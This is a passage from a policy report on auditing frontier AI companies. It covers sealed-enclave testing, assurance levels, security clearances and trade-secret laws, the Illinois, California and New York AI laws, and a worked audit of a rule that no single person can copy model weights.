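A 33 per cent slowdown would extend a 30-hour test to about 40 hours, which is a small delay in exchange for access that a company would otherwise refuse. The inspection tool itself causes a much larger slowdown. The table shows it made the unsealed model about three and a half times slower than normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma think evaluators could recover some of the lost speed by turning off the shortcut only for the layers they are examining.

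Speed is no longer a convincing reason to refuse a sealed test. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports that sealing alone adds 5 to 7 per cent to the running time of a 744-billion-parameter model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that changes to software and settings can remove most of the overhead on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This is a large improvement on the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran safety tests in an enclave at 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times the cost of AI processors.

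France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it considers enclaves a significant extra layer of defence. Nvidia's version includes proprietary components and undocumented functions, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), so outsiders can't easily check all of Nvidia's claims. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves to govern AI is that the hardware is hard to audit.

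An enclave will also run a badly designed program exactly as written. If the approved software sends the weights to another server, they leak without anyone breaking the encryption.

### Other routes to the same model

An enclave can prove facts about one run of a model, but it can't show that staff have no other route to the model. For example, an evaluator might test a model in an enclave and receive a valid report of which weights and software the enclave used. A second copy of the weights could be on an ordinary server, where one administrator can run it without its safeguards or a log. The report would be correct but would contain no sign of that copy. The company's claim that two people must approve any copying of the weights could be false even if every test in the enclave succeeded.

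A company could narrow this gap by storing the weights only in encrypted form and giving the key only to enclaves running approved software. An administrator who copied the file would then get nothing usable. But someone could have kept an unencrypted copy from training, or could change the list of approved software. To rule out both, an auditor would have to examine the company's storage, backups and permissions, which are part of the security architecture that companies are reluctant to show.

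Checking a whole data centre takes physical work too. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, treats guards and inspections as essential for making sure machines are correctly installed and wired. The system it describes would collect most of its evidence by tapping the network cables. This could help find a secret model, because the model's traffic would have to cross the network, but it would require far more of a company than lending an evaluator one sealed computer.

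Enclaves might still help with an audit of access controls. The company could put its permission lists and logs into one, and the auditor's program could return only the number of accounts that can copy the weights without a second approval, so the auditor wouldn't leave with details of the company's defences. But the program could count only the accounts on the lists it received, so the auditor would still need to check on site that the company had left nothing out.

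### Sharing secrets with part of the audit team

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining the whole company. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI and founded AVERI. The paper argues that testing individual models is insufficient because risk also depends on the company's hardware and management, and because a model can do harm before its release. Auditors would therefore study information security and the models that staff use internally, see records of decisions and of how the company divides its computing power, and interview employees.

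The company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Two members of a team of eight might read the network plan in the company's office and tell the other six only whether it supports the company's claims. Fewer people could then leak the plan, but six auditors would have to trust the judgement of two. The Field Detachment's supervisors had a similar problem, because they couldn't review work on programmes they had no access to. Choosing two auditors with different skills, and having each write up their conclusion separately, would help.

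The paper suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show even to the auditors. An auditor might ask how often staff had used emergency accounts in the past six months. The system could read the logs and answer "four times, twice without a second approval", without revealing the names of projects or servers.

That answer is only as good as the AI system and the files it receives. If the company's model writes the summary, the auditor is relying on the company's product to report on the company. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the model and run it in an enclave, where attestation could show that nobody had changed its instructions. The auditor could also read a small random sample of the original logs to check whether the summary missed anything.

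The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the paper specifies who gets the full report. Giving executives the full findings makes sense for most problems, since they have to fix them, but not for findings about the executives themselves.

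Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The Field Detachment's failings are a good argument for such a body.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in how much they can prove, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. As the level rises, they assume less and examine more of the organisation.

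AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at that level would see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says they could find negligence, selective reporting of results, and differences between a company's policies and its behaviour. It also says the paper urges AAL-2 audits within a year.

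This is roughly the level an audit of access controls would need to catch an administrator approving their own requests. The auditor would compare the written rule with actual permissions and logs, which would require no new technology.

At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-4 nor AAL-3 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They call for research to make both levels practical and affordable, and for the leading companies to try early versions, because the necessary tools and procedures are still immature.

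The second copy of the weights shows why deception is so hard to rule out. At a lower level of assurance, an auditor can take the company's list of copies, test the controls on each one and look for obvious omissions. To rule out deception, the auditor would need strong evidence that the list was complete, even if skilled engineers were trying to hide something. That would mean accounting for every powerful computer the company used, including rented ones, and everything those computers ran. An enclave can supply some of that evidence, but only for the machines the company admits to having.

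Even a thorough audit can go out of date quickly. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them stopped holding. For example, a finding that no single person can copy the weights could lapse on the day the company moves them to a new storage system.

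## Whether auditors of AI companies could be given clearances or an equivalent legal duty

Even a sealed computer can't show an auditor whether someone at the company has kept another copy of the weights elsewhere, so a person has to go in and look. AI companies might be more willing to admit that person if the government had vetted them and could prosecute them for leaking. An American security clearance involves both, but it protects government secrets, and an AI company's secrets normally belong to the company.

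### Who can get an American clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified information as information that officials have determined, under a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act, needs protection for national security. The current order, from 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. It normally doesn't cover a company's model weights and network plans, even if their theft would do great damage.

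An audit firm also can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the firm must need classified information to meet a legitimate U.S. or foreign government requirement. Once cleared, the firm may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only as many as the classified work requires. The rules forbid "a cache of cleared employees", so the firm couldn't have engineers cleared in advance for AI audits it might later be hired to do.

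If an audit firm wants to check the two-person rule at an AI company that does no classified work, no agency has grounds to sponsor the firm for clearances, because the audit involves no classified information. The AI company can't sponsor the firm either, because it has no clearance itself. Any clearances the auditors still held from other jobs would show only that they had passed a background investigation, because the special legal duties of clearance holders apply only to classified information. An auditor who posted the company's permission list online would break a contract, and perhaps trade secret law, but not the rules on classified information.

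The position changes if the company works for defence or intelligence agencies. In July 2025 DOD awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a month earlier Anthropic had announced models for agencies that handle classified information. If a company runs a model on a classified network, the network's settings and logs may be classified too, and an auditor would need a clearance to read them. A cleared AI company could then sponsor its audit firm for a clearance, but this would be awkward because the company would be helping to decide who was qualified to audit it. The clearance would also matter only for the classified copy of the model, while the same weights might be on ordinary servers that far more employees can access.

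The Code of Federal Regulations contains two narrower routes. An agency can request a limited facility clearance for a single contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. The Department of Homeland Security also runs a programme for sharing classified information with organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which might let an AI company's security staff read intelligence about hackers. Neither route makes the company's own secrets classified.

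Congress could change that by passing a law for model weights similar to the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private person worked it out without government help. Such a law would make clearances available to auditors, but it would also let officials decide who at the company could work on its main product, which is a very large concession to make for an audit.

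### Laws that already protect private secrets

Other federal laws protect companies' information without classifying it. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It also covers information about a company's processes and operations, so it would probably apply to a description of an AI company's defences. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The Act would bind government inspectors who audited an AI company, even if they had no clearance, but not the staff of a private evaluator such as METR or Accenture.

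In 2002 Congress passed a law to encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. A company that volunteers this information to the Department of Homeland Security can ask for it to be protected. The public then can't obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators can't use it for other purposes without the company's consent. Government contractors can receive it if they promise to protect it. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces the same penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act.

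The government counts information technology as critical infrastructure, so an AI company's account of its defences might qualify for protection. But the law protects information that a company gives to the government, not papers that a private auditor reads in the company's office. It also depends on companies volunteering the information, which makes it a poor basis for auditing companies that don't want to be audited.

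The nuclear industry offers a closer model. Most details of how a private company protects its nuclear power station, such as its guards, alarms and plan for resisting attackers, are not classified, but federal law has restricted them since 1980 as Safeguards Information. To read them, a person generally must need them for work, pass an FBI criminal records check using fingerprints, and pass a background check for trustworthiness. Anyone who receives the information, including a private contractor, must protect it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose fines, and a wilful breach can bring up to two years in prison, or more if the offender meant to harm the United States.

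An AI company's security architecture resembles a nuclear plant's in that a private company owns it and the public could suffer if someone stole the plans. But the nuclear rules cover only nuclear plants and materials, so an AI version would need a new law. Under that law, an outside body should decide whether an auditor has passed the background check. A nuclear plant's own management usually makes that decision, and an AI company could use the same power to keep out an awkward auditor.

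Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to apply only the minimum restrictions on disclosure needed for safety and security. An AI law would need a similar limit. Without it, a company could take a label meant to protect information like a server's address and use it to hide the fact that three people can each copy the weights.

AI companies seem to fear most an auditor who takes their training methods to a rival, and ordinary criminal law already covers that case. Anyone who steals a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that the theft will injure the owner, faces up to ten years in prison. The law wouldn't apply to an auditor who left a laptop on a train, and it would be hard to use against one who gave documents to a journalist and gained nothing.

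| Law | Whom it binds | Maximum prison term | Use against a private auditor of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Mainly federal employees | One year | None |
| Critical infrastructure law of 2002 | Federal employees, with contractors bound by contract | One year | None, unless the auditor works for the government |
| Safeguards Information rules | Anyone who receives the information | Two years, or more with intent to harm the country | None at present, but a good model |
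| Law on theft of trade secrets | Anyone | Ten years | Covers deliberate theft, but not carelessness |

### What the state laws require

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Two other states, California and New York, had already imposed safety and reporting duties on these developers, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither state's law has an equivalent audit requirement.

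The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes, including by its own staff. Every year, an auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and writes a detailed assessment of its internal controls. If the company's framework says that no single person can copy the weights, the audit should test that claim.

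The Illinois Act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. It also allows the company to set up what is in effect a secure reading room, by making the auditor read material on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and removal. A company could misuse these powers, since an auditor who can't take any notes will struggle to write a detailed assessment. The requirement to give necessary access presumably limits how far the company can go, but the Act doesn't specify who decides where that limit is.

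The Act doesn't require a background check. The audit firm must be competent and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The Act's fines apply to developers, so an auditor who leaks would be liable only under the company's contract and the general law.

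The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full report for as long as a model is in use and five years after that.

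Even when state officials ask for the report, the company may make the permitted redactions. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the Act gives them no clear right to it. A company could cite cybersecurity to black out a finding that its chief executive can switch off the logs, and the attorney general might never learn of it. The attorney general could sue over an improper redaction, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

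METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better in this respect because METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The Illinois Act doesn't give auditors this right, and it allows companies to impose confidentiality requirements that might prevent auditors from commenting.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has almost the same rules on redaction as New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January. Both laws require large developers to have a framework that covers protecting model weights from insiders, and forbid them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it. But neither law requires anyone independent to check whether they do.

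New York's original RAISE Act would have required a third party to review each AI company's safety plan and let the state's attorney general read the plan without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version takes effect in January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

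That power could be useful, because a company can protect itself from all three laws by writing a vague framework. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the security of its weights, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" that security. The department could perhaps use New York's wording to reject a statement like "we restrict access to model weights" and require the company to say how many people must approve a copy.

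*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. For access controls, California's law so far relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

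The laws may also miss the misuse that makes access controls important. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, through a model that helps to make certain weapons, escapes control, or commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an executive closely directed a model while it broke into a rival's network, the crime would have human oversight and so wouldn't meet the last condition. Using a model to compile files on critics would probably never cause enough damage to reach the threshold. An audit might still catch the weak control that allowed such misuse, because the framework has to cover insiders who copy weights, but the laws don't direct auditors to look for abuse of power.

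The penalties are small as well. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The threat of a trading ban gave Chinese companies a far stronger incentive.

### Waiting times, citizenship and a small pool of experts

If Congress or a state required full clearances for these audits, the wait would be a serious problem. A Top Secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2024, and Huawei's inspectors in Britain typically waited six months. An auditor who applied in January would start in about September, so the wait would take up most of an annual audit cycle. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors within weeks. Interim clearances exist, but they provide less assurance because they give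 access before the full investigation is complete.

Clearances would also exclude many qualified people. Only American citizens can hold a full clearance, though others can get limited access in rare cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared firm must be based in the United States and can't be under too much foreign influence. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which tested Google's model inside an enclave, could never qualify. Some of these limits may be an advantage for a company that fears Chinese spies. But its own staff may include many foreign citizens who can already access the systems being audited, and it would be odd to hold a visitor who reads permission lists to a stricter standard than the administrators who can change them.

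People who understand frontier AI companies often move between them and the bodies that study them. *Trust but Verify* lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic, another who works at the California office that receives companies' safety reports, and an advisory group member who is now at OpenAI. This shows how hard it would be to find auditors with no ties to the industry, though it doesn't make the report biased. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit jobs, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Both rules protect independence but shrink the pool of possible auditors.

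States have begun to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. California lawmakers passed measures in 2026 to create a register of AI auditors, bar unregistered people from offering audits, and have working groups draw up standards, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. A register could record an auditor's background check and past employers, so that each company wouldn't have to repeat the vetting. Auditors who leaked could also lose their registration, which may be a more credible threat than prison to someone who makes a living from audits.

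### Leaks by people with clearances

Vetting reduces the risk of a leak but can't remove it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took secret material home for about two decades. Investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of data from him, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had already caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

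All three men had clearances and knew they could go to prison. But none was an auditor, and roughly four million Americans are eligible for classified information, so three cases can't show that clearances generally fail. Nobody knows how many leaks go unnoticed, and Martin's case suggests that some last for years.

AI companies can learn most from how the material got out in these cases. Each man had access to far more than he needed, and could copy it or carry it away. The 50 terabytes found with Martin could have held 50 copies of the one-terabyte model from the earlier example. An auditor in a room with no phone, printer or network connection could leave with only notes and memories, even if the background check had missed something. A company's material would be safer with an uncleared auditor in a guarded room than with a cleared auditor using a laptop at home.

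The NSA responded by tightening access controls. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for systems administrators, the same control that the AI company in the running example claims to have.

### When the government is the one misusing the model

A clearance also makes the auditor dependent on the government. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to cut off an employee's access to classified information immediately when officials suspend or revoke the employee's clearance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An audit firm that relied on clearances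 would know that all its staff could lose access if it reported an unwelcome finding.

An auditor's clearance matters most if officials are involved in the misuse. Suppose an agency asks a few engineers at an AI company to run a model without safeguards to search for the government's critics. If the work is classified, only an auditor with a clearance could examine it. That auditor may be unable to tell the public, and the government would decide what counted as secret. The auditor could still complain to an inspector general or to Congress, so the clearance has some value. The state laws are unlikely to help, because they exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk.

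Federal officials would find it harder to remove an auditor vetted through a state register or by a private screening company. For a company with classified work, the best option might be a mixed team, in which most members check the ordinary systems and one or two cleared members check the classified ones. The public statement should then show which findings came from each group.

### The unpublished White House framework

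The standards for a review can be kept secret, as well as the evidence. An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of powerful AI models before their release. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by August 1 and showed it to a select group of technology companies. The administration didn't release it to the public, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce a freedom of information request for it.

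On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter in which more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it had to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that those developers were largely left out of the preview.

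The organisations hadn't read the framework, so their letter isn't evidence of whether it is good or bad, but their point about standards holds either way. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation. The same is true of access controls. If an auditor reports that a company "meets the standard" but the standard is secret, readers can't tell whether it requires two people to approve every copy of the weights or only a written policy on copying. DCSA's ratings of defence contractors already have this problem, though it is milder because the rules are public.

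Publishing a standard for access controls would reveal very little. "Two people must approve any copy, and neither can approve their own request" describes a common precaution and doesn't identify a server or an account. An attacker would learn more from a job advertisement that named the company's security software. The questions used to test a model's abilities may need to stay secret, but a company that prepares for an audit of its access controls by enforcing its own rule has done what the auditor wanted.

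### A worked audit of the two-person rule

The following design uses parts of the earlier arrangements to test the company's claim that no one person can copy its weights or run a model without leaving a log. It needs no new law, although a law like the nuclear one would strengthen it.

The audit firm sends four people, at least two of whom have managed permissions on large computer systems. A screening company that neither side owns checks their identities, criminal records and finances. Each auditor lists every employer and client of the past five years and agrees not to work for another AI developer for a year afterwards, a stricter version of the limits courts put on experts. The company has five working days to object to a person and must give a reason, such as a recent job at a rival. A referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, settles any dispute. The contract names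 the referee before the audit begins so the company can't look for a more favorable one later. The fee goes into an account the company can't freeze.

The auditors work on the company's machines in a room at its office, leave their phones outside, and never see the model weights.

| Material | Where the auditors examine it | What may leave the building |
|---|---|---|
| List of every place where weights are stored | Reading room | Whether the list matched other records |
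| Permissions, and six months of changes to them | Reading room, after the auditors watch staff export them from the live system | Number of people who could act alone |
| Logs of copies and model runs, without the text of prompts | Reading room | Number of entries checked and number lacking a second approval |
| Emergency accounts | Reading room and live test | Whether one person could use them to get round the rule |
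| Attempts to copy a dummy file or run a model unlogged | An employee's normal workstation | Number of attempts and successes |
| Interviews | A private room, with no manager present | Nothing that identifies the speaker |

The six months of changes would expose any last-minute clean-up. The auditors check the list of storage places against backup records and bills from data centres.

The auditors pick the samples on the day of the audit. Suppose the logs record 1,200 copies of the weights in six months, and 12 of them had no second approval. A random sample of 100 entries would miss all 12 about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them about 3 per cent of the time. A better method is to have a simple program check all 1,200 and to use a sample of original entries to confirm that the program works.

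For the live test, the auditors draw six names at random from the people with access to the storage systems, and add two administrators of their choice. Each person tries to copy a dummy file, first in the normal way and then by approving their own request from a second account. The administrators also try the emergency account. Afterwards, each of the eight tries to start a small test model with logging turned off. A company security officer watches and can stop any attempt that threatens a live service, but the report records every stop.

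The auditors write their full report on a company machine and leave it there, to avoid a leak like the one in Apple's case against Samsung. They take away only a draft public statement and the numbers behind it. Their notes and an encrypted copy of the evidence go to a law firm that both sides trust. Only the referee can order the firm to unlock them, if the company disputes a finding.

The company has ten working days to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct mistakes without influencing the conclusions. For each passage it wants redacted, the company must explain how publication would help someone break in or copy a valuable method; embarrassment isn't a valid reason. The referee settles disputes within a week and can delay publication for up to 60 days while the company repairs a weakness. If the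 auditors find that an executive can get round the rule, they tell the independent members of the board the same day. Similarly, Illinois doesn't require a company to share a whistleblower's report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

**What the public reads.** Suppose the audit finds one weakness and the company fixes it. The statement could say:

> In March 2028 we tested two claims by Example AI: that no one person can copy the weights of its most capable models, and that no one person can run one of those models without leaving a log. We chose the tests and the employees who took part. The first claim was false when we arrived, because one person could copy the weights by using an emergency account. The company closed this route on March 9, and when we tried it again on March 20 we could not copy anything. We found no sign in six months of logs that anyone had misused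 the account. The second claim held in all eight attempts. We compared the company's list of stored weights with its backup records and data-centre bills and found nothing missing, but we cannot rule out a hidden copy. We did not test copies on classified government networks. The company asked to remove four passages from the published version of our report, and the referee allowed it to remove two, both about how the emergency account works. These findings lapse on March 31, 2029, or earlier if the company moves the weights or changes its approval software.

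A thief who read this would learn about a route that no longer works, while a customer or legislator would learn that the company had made a false claim about its most valuable asset and how long it took to put that right. If the referee had refused all four redactions, or allowed forty, the statement would include that fact.

The audit might take four people two weeks on site, or 40 person-days. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took more than three times as much work. An AI company could run the audit every year for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training models. It could also have the auditors repeat the live part at short notice, which would take them a day or two.
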